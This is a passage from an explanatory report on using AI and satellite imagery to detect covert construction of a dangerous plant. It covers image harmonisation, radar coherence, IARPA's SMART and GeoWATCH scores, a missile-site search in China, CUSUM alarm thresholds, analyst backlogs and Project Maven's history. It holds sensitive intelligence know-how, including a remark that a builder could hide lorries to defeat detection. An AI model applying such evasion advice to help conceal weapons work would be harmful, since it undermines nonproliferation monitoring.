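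AI could help most here by improving the ranking. If the software put 38 of the 40 real sites in its top 50, the chance of accepting the site would rise to 95%, and the wait would still be two days. Doubling the number of sharp images would let the defenders accept 100 cues a day, but would raise the chance to only 90%. Neither improvement would be enough in the rainy season, when one attempt in ten is clear and 120 attempts settle only 12 cues. The defenders would then have to reject nearly every cue or take the sharp images by radar.

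### When the satellites look in the wrong places

A cueing system can use up its images on places the defenders already know about. In JPL's system, 27 of the 478 volcanoes produced more than 90% of the alerts. Each of the 27 produced about 22,000, and each of the others produced fewer than 150. Some of the 27 were active, but the software also counted an unchanged warning level as a new alert every time it checked. The defenders' records would show this failure as many cues with the same coordinates and many sharp images that did not change anyone's assessment. Merging the repeats solves most of the problem, provided that the software still raises a new cue when somebody adds a building to a known factory.

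Sites that never raise a cue leave no entry in the records, so they are harder to find. Sometimes a site raises no cue because a source is broken. One satellite-based heat detection service gave JPL's system only 891 alerts, far fewer than Mason and colleagues expected, probably because its web page had changed format. Counting each source's alerts every week would reveal a fault like that, but not a site that the sensors cannot distinguish from its surroundings. To estimate how many such sites there are, the defenders need a list of sites they learned about in another way, such as from company announcements. If the list includes 100 factories that opened last year and only 70 raised a cue, the system missed 30% of these ordinary factories, and it may miss a larger share of those that builders try to hide.

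A tasking system can also leave quiet regions with too few images. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) explains that many existing methods for choosing targets in orbit are "greedy", meaning that they take the highest immediate reward available. A building site that scores 0.32 can then be passed over every day for months in favor of a ship that scores 0.46. New images can make this worse by raising new cues, which often draw still more attention to the places that satellites already photograph.

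In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, Scolese (2026) says the NRO plans to use AI agents to monitor gaps in its information. But he ties the resulting collection to military priorities, and a region that is nobody's priority might not count as a gap. He also says the agency can check whether an AI system's results are acceptable but has difficulty proving that they are the best possible. A scheduler can fill every slot with a reasonable target and still neglect half a country. Analysts can detect this neglect by checking the age of the last sharp image in each region, for example if it is typically five days around the ports and 400 days in the interior.

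The defenders can counter this by raising a cue's score the longer it waits, or by reserving some images for places the software ranked low. Under the strictest rule in the example, they have about ten clear images a day to spare. If they used these to check cues picked at random from the 150 rejected each day, they would find about 20 real construction sites a month that the ranking had missed, enough to show what kinds of site it gets wrong. But each time a rejected site raised a cue, it would have only a one-in-fifteen chance of being checked. With a new cue every ten days, the first random check would come an average of 140 days after the first cue, on about day 170, when the roofs are already on.

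## Finding new construction automatically

In the example, a cue on day 30 leads to a sharp image of the site on day 32. Change-detection software produces that cue by comparing new images of the country with older ones. Waiting for enough images to tell a building site from a ploughed field takes up most of the thirty days. The number of images needed depends on the method.

### Making images comparable

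Two pictures of an unchanged place never match exactly, so software has to remove the differences caused by the camera, the air and the sun before it looks for real changes. It first aligns the images by matching fixed features, such as road junctions, and shifting or stretching one picture until they line up. If an image ends up one ten-metre pixel too far east, a warehouse 100 metres square seems to have lost a strip of ten pixels on one side and gained ten on the other, and the same error can appear at thousands of other edges across a city.

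Tall buildings cause errors that aligning the images at ground level can't fix. A satellite looking down at 20 degrees from the vertical records the top of a 50-metre tower about 18 metres away from its base. If the next satellite looks from the opposite side at the same angle, the roof appears to move about 36 metres between the two images. Software can correct for this only if it has the building's height.

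The software then corrects for haze and the angle of the sun to estimate surface reflectance, the share of sunlight that the ground reflects. It also adjusts for the slightly different colours that cameras on different satellites record. SMART, the American research programme on detecting construction, calls the whole process harmonisation and made it one of its two research goals.

Harmonisation saves time because it lets the software treat images from several satellites as one series. In the invented country's dry season, the ten-metre cameras provide a usable image every 10 days on average. Landsat satellites that pass every eight days would provide one every 16 days. Together they would provide one about every six days, so the wait for two further images would fall from 20 days to about 12.

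### From two dates to a seasonal pattern

The simplest method subtracts an old image from a new one and flags pixels that differ by more than a set amount. For cleared land, a common measure is

vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

where each term is the reflectance in that colour. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red. A crop that reflects 45% of one and 5% of the other scores 0.8, while bare soil with 25% and 20% scores about 0.11. Software that flags any fall of more than 0.3 would therefore detect the invented site in the first clear image after the machines arrive.

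An article on Space Today explains that software can't simply send an alert when green turns to brown, because the change might be clear-cutting rather than construction. Such an alert would also flag every field that a farmer had just harvested. The article quotes SMART's manager, Jack Cooper, as saying that what defines heavy construction is how all the pieces fit together over time.

A better method learns what each pixel normally looks like through the year. From several years of past images, the software fits a curve such as

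expected value on day t = a + bt + c × cos(2πt/365) + d × sin(2πt/365)

Here a is the starting level, b is a slow trend, and c and d set the size and timing of the yearly cycle. If a field turns brown every September, the curve falls every September too, so the harvest raises no flag, but a field that turns brown in May and stays brown does raise one. *Broad-area-search of new construction using time series analysis* (Tang, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) uses Landsat and Sentinel-2 images together.

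The software usually requires several departures in a row, because a thin cloud or a shadow can spoil one image. The invented country has ten billion ten-metre pixels. If 1% of them departed from the curve by chance in each image, one sweep would produce 100 million false changes. Requiring three departures in a row would leave only 10,000 if the errors were independent. They are not independent during a drought, which browns the same fields for months.

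A seasonal curve can also hide a real site. If the builder clears the land just after the harvest, the bare ground matches the curve. If the curve is based only on the vegetation index, it might show no departure until months later, when the next crop should have come up. Measuring other colours helps only once the crew has laid concrete or gravel, which don't look like soil.

### Comparing two radar passes

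Radar offers another way to detect disturbed ground. Besides the strength of each echo, a radar satellite records its phase, meaning the point that the returning wave has reached in its cycle. The phase depends on the distance to the ground and on how stones, stems and walls are arranged within the pixel. If nothing moves between two passes from nearly the same point in space, the phase differences in neighbouring pixels agree. Coherence measures how well they agree:

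γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

The sums run over a small window of pixels. For each pixel, s₁ and s₂ are complex numbers that give the strength and phase of the echo on each pass. The star reverses the sign of the phase, so multiplying the two gives the phase difference.

Suppose a window has four pixels with equally strong echoes. If the phase has changed by 10 degrees in all four, the terms point the same way and γ is 1. If it has changed by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the terms cancel and γ is 0. In real windows, γ rarely reaches zero. With 25 independent pixels and completely random changes, it still averages about 0.18, so small windows make disturbed ground look more stable than it is.

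Coherence is sensitive to very small movements. Sentinel-1 uses a wavelength of about 5.6 cm, and the pulse travels out and back, so moving a surface 1.4 cm towards the satellite shifts the phase of its echo by half a cycle. Coherence stays high if a whole patch of ground sinks evenly, because every pixel changes by the same amount, but it falls sharply when an excavator shifts each part of the ground differently.

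In a desert or a gravel yard, a sudden loss of coherence is good evidence of digging or heavy traffic. On farmland it is very weak evidence, because wind, rain and growth move the leaves between passes and reduce coherence anyway. Construction on a wheat field may be easier to detect later, when coherence rises because concrete stays still between passes.

Villamil Lopez and Stilla (2022), in *Monitoring of Construction Activity by Change Detection on SAR Time Series*, avoid the problem with vegetation by tracking strong, point-like echoes. Man-made objects produce these echoes, so a new one suggests that somebody has put up a structure or parked a machine. This method should raise fewer false alarms than looking for a loss of coherence, but it detects construction on bare ground later, because clearing a field adds no steel or walls.

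Coarse radar is more useful for monitoring a site that is already on a list. In *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery*, Harner, Groener and Pritt (2020) used the texture of Sentinel-1 images to track activity levels at a chosen location. The images came every 12 days and were too coarse to show most vehicles clearly. The defenders could use this method to check whether work at a flagged site was continuing, but they would have to find the site first.

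### What SMART asked its software to find

SMART is a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its web page, *SMART*, promises "timely discovery" of change and even the end of strategic surprise. The task was to search a region for construction sites larger than 8,000 m², draw a boundary around each and label every image of it as "no activity", for the time before work starts, or as one of three phases of construction.

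The programme counts factories, power plants, shops, schools and blocks of flats as heavy construction. It excludes detached houses, golf courses, solar farms, most roads, and land cleared but not built on. These exclusions suit a general search but could hurt a search for weapons. Software trained to ignore roads and isolated clearings may miss the early stages of a missile field if they consist of roads and small clearings. At the invented site, the defenders would learn from a correct label that somebody was putting up large buildings, but not what the buildings were for.

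To train and test the software, people had to find real construction sites and date them. Goldberg and colleagues report 1,174 carefully labelled construction sites and 516 examples of other large changes, in 25 regions covering more than 4,600 km². The staff had hoped to use official lists of building projects, but these were often incomplete or unavailable, so they searched old images in Google Earth. They had also planned to label finer phases of construction but dropped the plan because the available images didn't show them reliably. A larger, less exact set adds more than 28,500 sites, with start and end dates but no phases.

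The average activity lasted about two years, and the median site had 35 labelled observations. If these were spread evenly, they would be about three weeks apart, so even the "true" start dates can be wrong by weeks, which matters for a site that will be finished in 300 days.

SMART scores the search mainly by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sites that are real) with detection probability R (the share of real sites that the software flags):

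F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a region has 100 sites and the software flags 80 places, 40 of them correctly, then precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. The programme also counts false alarms per unit of area and measures how much of the region the false alarms cover. Without the area measure, software could draw one outline around half a city and still score well.

For phases, SMART measures the average gap between the true date a site entered a phase and the date the software gives. This shows how accurately the software dates a phase, not how soon it could have detected it. Suppose work began on 1 March 2018. Software that analyses the whole archive in 2021 might put the start at 11 March 2018, an error of only ten days. But if it needed images from 2019 to reach that answer, it could not have provided a warning in 2018.

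Time to detect would be the time from the start of work to the first flag. Goldberg and colleagues do not list it among their metrics. At that stage the teams received all the images of a region at once, and the programme was still planning to test software on small batches as they arrived. According to Ramirez, Overman and colleagues in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), an evaluation by Ratto and colleagues in SPIE's *Geospatial Informatics XV* (2025) also treats the task as finding sites and classifying their phases.

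### How GeoWATCH searches

The best-documented software from SMART is GeoWATCH, by the American company Kitware and several partners. Its core is a neural network that labels each pixel across a series of images. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The program cuts every image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds the patch's position, date and satellite. The network then compares patches across locations, dates and types of image. It produces a heatmap for each date, with high values where it finds construction.

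The network learns what construction looks like from the labelled sites, whereas a seasonal curve needs a person to write it down. It learns to classify bare soil followed by foundations and a roof as construction, and bare soil followed by wheat as something else. But the two cases differ only in the later images, which don't exist yet on day 30.

*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage search. The coarse stage works at ten metres per pixel and combines all of a satellite's images from one year into a single median image. The network scores these yearly images for signs of construction, and the program keeps each pixel whose highest score in any year exceeds 0.375. It then outlines the areas these pixels form and discards areas smaller than 7,200 m² or larger than 8 km². It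 sets the start and end of the activity from the years in which the average score inside an outline is at least 0.3.

The closer stage examines each outline at two metres per pixel. It uses every available image from the sharp WorldView satellites and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month. A network labels the phases, and the program then rejects sites with low scores, redraws the boundaries and takes the date of the first image labelled "site preparation" as the start date. According to Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview*, the network typically receives seven images spread over two years, or about one every four months.

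Yearly medians are useful for looking back over an archive because they reduce the effect of moving clouds and shadows, and of crops that cover a field for only part of the year. They are much too slow for a warning. If construction starts on 1 March and clear images are spread evenly through the year, most of that year's images show the site, and so does their median. But nobody can calculate the full-year median until 31 December, which is day 305, and the plant in the example starts operating on day 300. If work starts on 1 September, most of that year's images still show the old field, and the change may not appear until the next year's median is complete, 486 days later. Averaged over all possible start dates, the delay is about a year.

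The defenders could recalculate the median every week from the latest 12 months of images. The median would then show the site after about six months, a month after the roofs go on. A shorter period would show the site sooner but leave fewer clear images to cancel out the bad ones. GeoWATCH was still suited to SMART, because the tests rewarded finding sites anywhere in almost eight years of images. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) opens with the same point, that in satellite imagery "hindsight is 20/20".

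BlackSky's software for SMART uses a different method but also works retrospectively. McVicar and colleagues process each image separately to find shapes on the ground, then combine the results over time. Their network receives sequences of ten images that include the beginning, middle and end of the series. They show convincing examples from Florida and New Zealand but give no scores, so readers can't tell how many sites the software missed.

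### What the published scores mean

Greenwell and colleagues published scores for the coarse search, which used only free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. Their best network had an average F1 of 43.1% over 17 regions. If precision and detection probability were equal, it would have found 43 of every 100 sites, and 57 of every 100 flags would have been false. With the same F1, the detection probability could be as low as 27% if every flag was correct, or as high as 100% if only 27% of flags were correct.

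The same network scored 98% on the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well it ranks individual pixels. Both figures are correct. The pixel score is high because nearly all pixels contain no construction and the network easily gives most of them low scores, but defenders have to act on whole sites. On average, false alarms covered 2.5% of each search region. The same share of the invented country would be 25,000 km², although the test regions were cities and may not represent the countryside.

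F1 varied widely by region, from zero in the Peruvian region to 71% in Bahrain. It ranged from 8% to 59% among five American regions and from 23% to 67% among four in Brazil. A region with few sites can score badly by chance, so the zero may exaggerate the problem. Still, defenders can't assume that the average from the test regions holds in a country where they have no labelled examples.

Greenwell and colleagues found that the results hardly changed whether they gave the network five images or 15 from the same six-year period. That is encouraging for cloudy countries, where clear images are scarcer, but the network was working with hindsight. In the main experiments, its 11 images ran from three years before the central date to three years after it. Without the later images, the network would lose much of its evidence, and the paper reports no score for that case.

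Neither this paper nor the one on GeoWATCH reports the time to detect, although SMART's public data would allow researchers to measure it. For sites with known phase dates, they could give the software one satellite image at a time, in chronological order, and record when it first flagged each site. They would also have to count the false alarms up to that point, because software that flagged everything on the first day would otherwise get a perfect score.

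### Foundation models and bought-in detection

An Earth-observation foundation model is a large network that learns general features from huge numbers of mostly unlabelled images, so researchers can adapt it to a new task with far fewer labels. In their review, Ramirez and colleagues cite SkySense, which learns from sequences of optical and radar images, and OlmoEarth, which learns from several kinds of Earth-observation data. They conclude that such models mainly provide features for other software to use, and that few researchers have studied how activity at one site progresses when images are sparse.

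There is some evidence that the approach helps detect construction. Greenwell and colleagues trained a network on Landsat and Sentinel-2 images alone and got an F1 of 30.5%. F1 rose to 36% when they added land cover maps, along with features from a network that had learned, without labels, to put pairs of satellite images in the right order. Their system was much smaller than today's foundation models, and because they tested the two additions together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning without labels.

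Ramirez and colleagues have since turned SMART's labels into a training set for models that give written answers to questions about construction. The set contains 21,837 Sentinel-2 images and about 2.3 million comparisons between pairs of dates. They present it as groundwork and report no final test results. Although this is still unproven, a model trained this way might recognise a factory's foundations from fewer images than GeoWATCH needs, which would be the most valuable improvement for early warning.

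The US government also buys detections from companies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American military and intelligence services, does this through a programme called Luno. In September 2024 it chose ten companies to compete for up to $290 million of work under the first contract, Luno A. Buying a service lets the agency use new software without building it, but the agency has to check the seller's accuracy claims. For a construction search, it would need the same replay test on known sites, with the delay measured from the start of construction. A deadline that starts when the satellite takes the picture, like the one in Maxar's object-detection contract, leaves out the weeks that may pass before the software has enough pictures.

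### The delay at the invented site

The defenders' software in the example compares each new ten-metre image with the normal seasonal pattern, rather than using yearly medians, and raises a cue after three departures in a row. The table shows when the last image needed would arrive on average, assuming the software recognises the site each time. The radar column assumes a pass every six days and ground where radar can detect the clearing.

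| Images needed after work begins | Cameras, dry season | Cameras, rainy season | Radar, either season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 9 | day 49 | day 4 |
| 2 | day 19 | day 99 | day 10 |
| 3 | day 29 | day 149 | day 16 |

If processing the images and ranking the results takes a day, the dry-season cue comes on day 30. The first image took nine days to arrive, and the flagging step added about 21 more. In the rainy season, cameras alone would produce the cue on about day 150, just as the builder finishes the roofs.

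Faster computers would save almost none of this time. Greenwell and colleagues recorded more than 1,200 runs of their network, which took 7.25 days in total, or about nine minutes each. If each run covered an average SMART region, about 180 km², one machine would need roughly a month to process the whole invented country, and a hundred machines would need eight hours.

Better software could save up to 20 days by raising a reliable cue from the first image instead of the third. It might detect the shape of an access road or the straight edge of an excavation, which a seasonal curve for single pixels misses. But on day 9 the builder has cleared only nine hectares, and at ten metres per pixel no software will be able to tell some of these sites from a ploughed field. The defenders could point a sharp camera at every such patch, but accepting too many cues creates long queues.

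The day 30 date also applies only to a site that the software flags. SMART's published scores suggest that software can miss many sites even with years of later images. For a missed site, the delay lasts until the site changes enough to be recognised or another source reveals it.

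## Setting the alarm threshold for rare targets

The defenders learned from the cue on day 30 that somebody was building something, but the invented country has 20,000 other construction sites. Suppose they add software that examines images of these sites and raises an alarm when one looks like the dangerous plant. If the alarm threshold is low, nearly all the alarms will be false, but if it is high, the software may need many more images before it flags the actual plant.

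### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the software flags the dangerous plant 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites. If the defenders run it once on all 20,001 sites, it will flag about 200 ordinary ones and almost certainly the plant. Each flagged site therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being the plant.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

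The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence at the dangerous plant divided by the chance of seeing it at an ordinary site. Here it is 99% / 1%, or 99. The odds were 1 to 20,000 before the flag, so they are 99 to 20,000 after it, or about 1 to 200.

Catching the plant more reliably would hardly help, because even a 100% detection rate would raise the likelihood ratio only from 99 to 100. Cutting the share of ordinary sites flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise the ratio to 990 and the chance that a flag is right to 4.7%. For a flag to have an even chance of being right, the defenders would need software that flags only about one ordinary site in 20,000.

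Checking a flagged site again in later images might be easier, but software that mistakes a fertiliser factory for the dangerous plant on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. Repeated flags would then add less evidence than if the errors were independent from one image to the next. With independent errors, a second flag would improve the odds that the site is the dangerous plant to about 1 to 2, and a third to about 49 to 1.

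### The search for missile sites in China

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) at the University of Missouri measured how much software helps people find a rare target. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, they compared searches of about 88,640 km² along China's south-eastern coast, an area with 16 missile sites, or one for every 5,500 km².

Three students first searched by eye. They averaged about 700 hours' experience with satellite images but had none with missile sites. They took 77, 62 and 42 hours and found 15, 12 and 14 of the sites, respectively. All three found two sites that were missing from the public list the researchers had started with.

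The researchers then trained a neural network on 94 missile sites elsewhere in China. With so few examples, they made about 9,500 versions of each picture by rotating, mirroring and shifting it and removing the colour. They divided the search area into more than 19.6 million overlapping squares, each 256 metres wide. The network flagged 9,278 squares, and a second program merged neighbouring flags into 2,079 candidates, which covered 0.15% of the area.

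In earlier tests, the network had wrongly flagged 1.6% of images without a missile site. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 315,000 squares in the search area. Its actual error rate was far lower, probably because much of the countryside is easy to rule out. Even so, fewer than 1% of the candidates (15 of 2,079) were real missile sites.

Four novices, who had never analysed satellite images, then accepted or rejected the candidates one at a time. They took 42 minutes on average, or 1.2 seconds per candidate. Their average F1 was about 90%, the same as that of the students who searched by eye. The visual search had covered slightly more ground, but Marcum and colleagues estimated that it would have taken 57.2 hours for the same area, 81 times as long as the novices took. Two people with more experience took about as long as the novices, and each found 15 of the 16 sites without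 a false alarm. The remaining site was not among the candidates because the second program had discarded the network's detection of it as an isolated flag.

### What "81 times faster" leaves out

The 42 minutes includes only people's time. The researchers' computers took about 23 hours to prepare the training images and train the network, and about 13 hours to scan the area. Preparing the search images took up to eight hours for each of ten map squares, or up to 80 hours if one server processed the squares one after another. A first search could therefore have taken longer from start to finish than the 57 hours one student needed. A second search would not need the training, and more or newer machines would shorten the rest.

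The researchers also didn't have to wait for a satellite, because they downloaded existing images. They left about 5,120 km² out of the automated search because the available images of that area were too coarse. In the invented country, waiting for images takes up most of the 30 days before the cue.

The labour saving would still matter there. Searching 1,000,000 km² once by eye would take about 645 hours at the students' pace, or a working week for 16 analysts. One person working at the novices' pace could review the software's candidates in a day.

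The target in China was also unusually easy to describe. A typical missile site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, and the researchers were looking for finished ones. A chemical plant with half its foundations laid has no such pattern, and the defenders may not have 94 examples of the kind of plant they fear. The total of 16 also includes only sites that somebody recognised, so failing to find one disguised as a farm would not have lowered anyone's score.

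### Getting more evidence from one image

In the follow-up study *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy could still make 88,000 errors over 10,000 km² of half-metre-resolution images. To reduce the errors, they had software look for the parts of a missile site as well as the whole site.

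A newer network first proposed 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites. Other networks then searched a sharper image of each candidate for launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of launchers. A small network combined the results, keeping all 16 real sites and cutting the false ones from 338 to 39. With another setting, the software missed one real site but left only 11 false ones.

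Checking the parts raised the odds that a candidate was real from 16:338 to 16:39, a nearly ninefold increase. The check didn't require waiting for a new image, which makes it a promising use of AI for early warning. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of parts and methods on the same 16 sites, and the best one probably did well partly by luck.

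### Adding up evidence over repeated looks

When one image is not enough, the defenders can combine the evidence from several. Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihood ratios, which is the same as adding the logarithms of those ratios, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A likelihood ratio of 99 equals 4.6 nats, and the ratio of 20,000 needed for even odds equals 9.9.

In sequential detection, software updates the total after every look and then either raises an alarm or waits for the next look. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the idea to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's method raised an alarm when a single measurement crossed a limit, and it ignored all the earlier ones. E. S. Page proposed keeping a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

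new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + ln(likelihood ratio of the latest look))

The software raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of ordinary looks does not build up a deficit that would delay the alarm once something changes.

Suppose that images of an ordinary construction site show ten heavy lorries on average, with a standard deviation of three, and that images of the dangerous plant would show 13. If the counts follow a bell curve, the evidence from one look is

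ln(likelihood ratio) = (lorries − 10)/3 − 1/2

A count of 16 lorries adds 1.5 nats to the sum, and a count of 10 subtracts 0.5. If five images show 10, 16, 13, 7 and 16 lorries, the sum after each image is 0, 1.5, 2, 0.5 and 2. On average, a look at the dangerous plant adds half a nat. This average is the information per look, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The software that produced the day 30 cue used a cruder rule of the same kind. It counted every departure from the seasonal pattern equally and reset the count to zero after one normal image. That was good enough for a field that had turned to bare soil, which is strong evidence of construction, but evidence that the construction is dangerous is usually much weaker.

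### How long the alarm takes

For rare false alarms, the delay is roughly

mean delay in looks = ln(mean looks between false alarms) / information per look

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this formula to language models that start making things up. It explains the numerator as the evidence the software must collect before it can raise an alarm, and the denominator as the amount of evidence each look supplies.

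The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, Page's method achieves this delay and no method can beat it by a meaningful margin. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes came from collaborations with researchers at JPL.

With half a nat per look and one false alarm per 1,000 looks, the mean delay is 6.9 / 0.5, or about 14 looks. At one false alarm per million looks, it is 13.8 / 0.5, or about 28. The table also covers a plant that is easier to recognise and one that is harder.

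| Average lorries at the plant | Information per look | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 looks | Delay at one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 nats | 3 to 4 looks | 7 looks |
| 13 | 0.5 nats | 14 looks | 28 looks |
| 11.5 | 0.125 nats | 55 looks | 111 looks |

Suppose an alarm takes either 14 or 28 looks, depending on the threshold, and the first look is the sharp image on day 32. If the defenders get a usable image every day, the alarm comes around day 45 or day 59. If they get one every ten days, it comes around day 162, when the roofs are already on, or day 302, when the plant has been operating for two days.

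These are averages. When the mean is 14 looks, about one alarm in ten takes more than 24.

### Why more sites cost less time than weaker evidence

If the defenders look at 20,001 sites every day and accept one false alarm per 1,000 looks, they get about 20 false alarms a day. At one per million looks, they get about one every 50 days. The stricter threshold delays detection by only 14 more looks, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate. If they watched 100 times as many sites and wanted no more false alarms in total, the delay would grow by only nine looks.

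Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations support this. They used a related method on evidence worth exactly half a nat per look. Cutting the probability of a false alarm by a factor of 100 raised the average delay from 18.6 looks to 27.6.

Weak evidence adds much more delay. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), the delay is inversely proportional to the information per look, so faint changes take a long time to detect. Halving the number of extra lorries, from three to one and a half, cuts the information to a quarter and makes the delay four times as long. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the change was a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be 0.3 lorries here. It was invisible on a graph of the data, and their method took about 500 looks to detect it.

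Watching more sites still takes more images. The defenders get about 60 clear, sharp images a day, enough to photograph 60 sites daily or 600 sites once every ten days. Photographing all 20,001 sites once would take 333 days. Low-resolution satellites can cover them all, but their images can't show individual lorries, so each look would probably be worth much less than half a nat.

The defenders could save images by dropping sites that look ordinary. Page's method never dismisses a site, but an older test by Abraham Wald does so when the site's score falls to a second, lower threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that Wald's test needs the fewest looks on average for given error rates, if the looks are independent. If the defenders accepted a 1% chance of wrongly dropping the plant, they could dismiss a typical ordinary site after about nine looks and use its images for another site.

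AI would help most by extracting more information from each image. If combining the lorry count with other signs, such as the shape of the foundations, raised the information per image from half a nat to one nat, the detection delay at one false alarm per 1,000 looks would fall from 14 looks to seven. With an image every ten days, that would save 70 days.

### When repeated looks add little

The formula assumes that each look provides fresh evidence, which is often wrong for a construction site. If lorries stay for four days at a time, four daily images contain little more evidence than one. After 14 daily looks at the plant, the sum might be 6.9 nats when the evidence was really worth about 1.7. The defenders would then think the odds had risen a thousandfold when the actual increase was less than sixfold.

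Ordinary sites also differ from one another. A cement works that always has 13 lorries outside will trigger the alarm about as quickly as the dangerous plant. If 1% of the ordinary sites are like this, 200 of them will trigger it, and counting their lorries again will never clear them. The defenders could instead compare each site with its own earlier counts. A new site has none, so they would need other evidence, such as a delivery record that explains the lorries.

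According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), T. L. Lai showed in 1998 that the delay result still holds with some dependence between looks if the average evidence per look settles at a constant. But the software must then evaluate each look in light of the earlier ones, so the defenders have to know how strongly the looks depend on one another.

The defenders also have to know what both ordinary sites and target sites look like. The 20,000 ordinary sites supply plenty of examples, but there may be no examples of a target site. Lorden proposed a version of Page's method that estimates the size of the change from the data. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for certain families of probability distributions, it has about the same delay as Page's method when false alarms are very rare. Lorden's version would help if the defenders knew to count lorries but didn't know how many to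 expect, but not if the plant received its machines by rail.

The builder would gain little from timing the work to avoid an alarm, because Lorden's measure of delay already allows for an opponent who sees the defenders' data and starts at the worst moment for them. For Page's method, that moment is when the sum is at zero, as the formula assumes. Reducing the evidence in each image would work much better. If the builder kept the three extra lorries out of sight, the images would provide no information about the buildup, and only chance would set off the alarm.

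## Clearing the analysts' queue with Project Maven

On day 32 the defenders have a sharp image of the invented site, but it is in a queue of images that no analyst has looked at yet. The Pentagon founded Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, because queues like this had grown too long for its analysts to clear.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose the defenders' office receives 120 images a day and its analysts can examine 100. The backlog grows by 20 a day, to 2,000 images after 100 days and 7,300 after a year. If the analysts always take the oldest image first, then

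wait in days = backlog / images examined per day

After the office has run for 100 days, a new image therefore waits 20 days, and after a year it waits 73 days. The analysts are only a sixth short of the capacity they need, but the wait grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

Few offices examine images strictly in order of arrival. Suppose half of the 120 images show ports and airfields that the defenders check every day, and the other 60 are the clear images from the search for new construction. The analysts examine the ports and airfields first, which leaves time for 40 construction images. All 20 images left unexamined each day are therefore from the construction search.

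By day 32 the defenders have been running the search for 62 days, so 1,240 construction images are waiting. Analysts look at 40 of these a day, so they reach the image of the invented site on day 63, after it has waited 31 days. In a single queue it would have waited about 12 days. If a crisis raised the number of port and airfield images to 100 a day, the analysts would not look at any construction images until the crisis ended.

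Some offices might keep the queue short by deleting old images that nobody has examined. Their records would look much better, but the analysts would never see a third of the construction images.

### How many images arrive

Real offices have faced far worse shortages of analysts. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen write in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the US military had more drone cameras recording than trained analysts to watch the video, and some of the footage went unwatched. They also quote Maxar's chief technology officer, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites.

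That figure depends on how closely the analyst looks. At 2,000 working hours a year, 85 years is 170,000 hours. At the pace of the students who searched China's coast for missile sites, an analyst could cover about 260 million km² in that time, far more than Earth's land area. Maxar's satellites photograph far less than that in a day, so the estimate must be based on a much slower and more thorough inspection. Maxar also sells software that does this work.

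The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US imagery agency, forecasts in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on its website, that its data could triple within five to ten years. At that rate, data would grow 12% to 25% a year, and an office that can just keep up today would have to speed up by the same percentage every year. The forecast includes satellites that are not yet fully operational, so it depends on launches and budgets. Some of the growth has already happened. Edwards (2026) reports in *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* that the NRO added its new satellites in only two years. Analysts' work may not triple along with the data, because some of the new data will show the same ground in finer detail.

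### From drone video to a shared platform

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. The project began with Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who wanted AI to go through drone video. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration in which software put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The Pentagon approved the project in April 2017, and by the end of the year special operations troops in Somalia had the software.

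They found it useless and disconnected it. Later versions sometimes helped, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of the detections were wrong, and each error gave the analysts more to check.

Google supplied some of the early algorithms. In 2018 its employees protested when they learned of the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. Another firm then maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought the firm and ended its work on Maven. Meanwhile, the data analysis company Palantir had become the project's main partner and was building what became Maven Smart System, a platform to display Maven's detections alongside other data.

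In 2020 Maven's developers began training models on satellite photographs, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for choosing targets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

NGA took over the imagery work in January 2023. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes NGA Maven, the agency's own tool for analysing imagery, from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines imagery with many other sources. For the invented site, NGA's tool could shorten the wait for a first look, while Palantir's platform would also help analysts with the work that follows.

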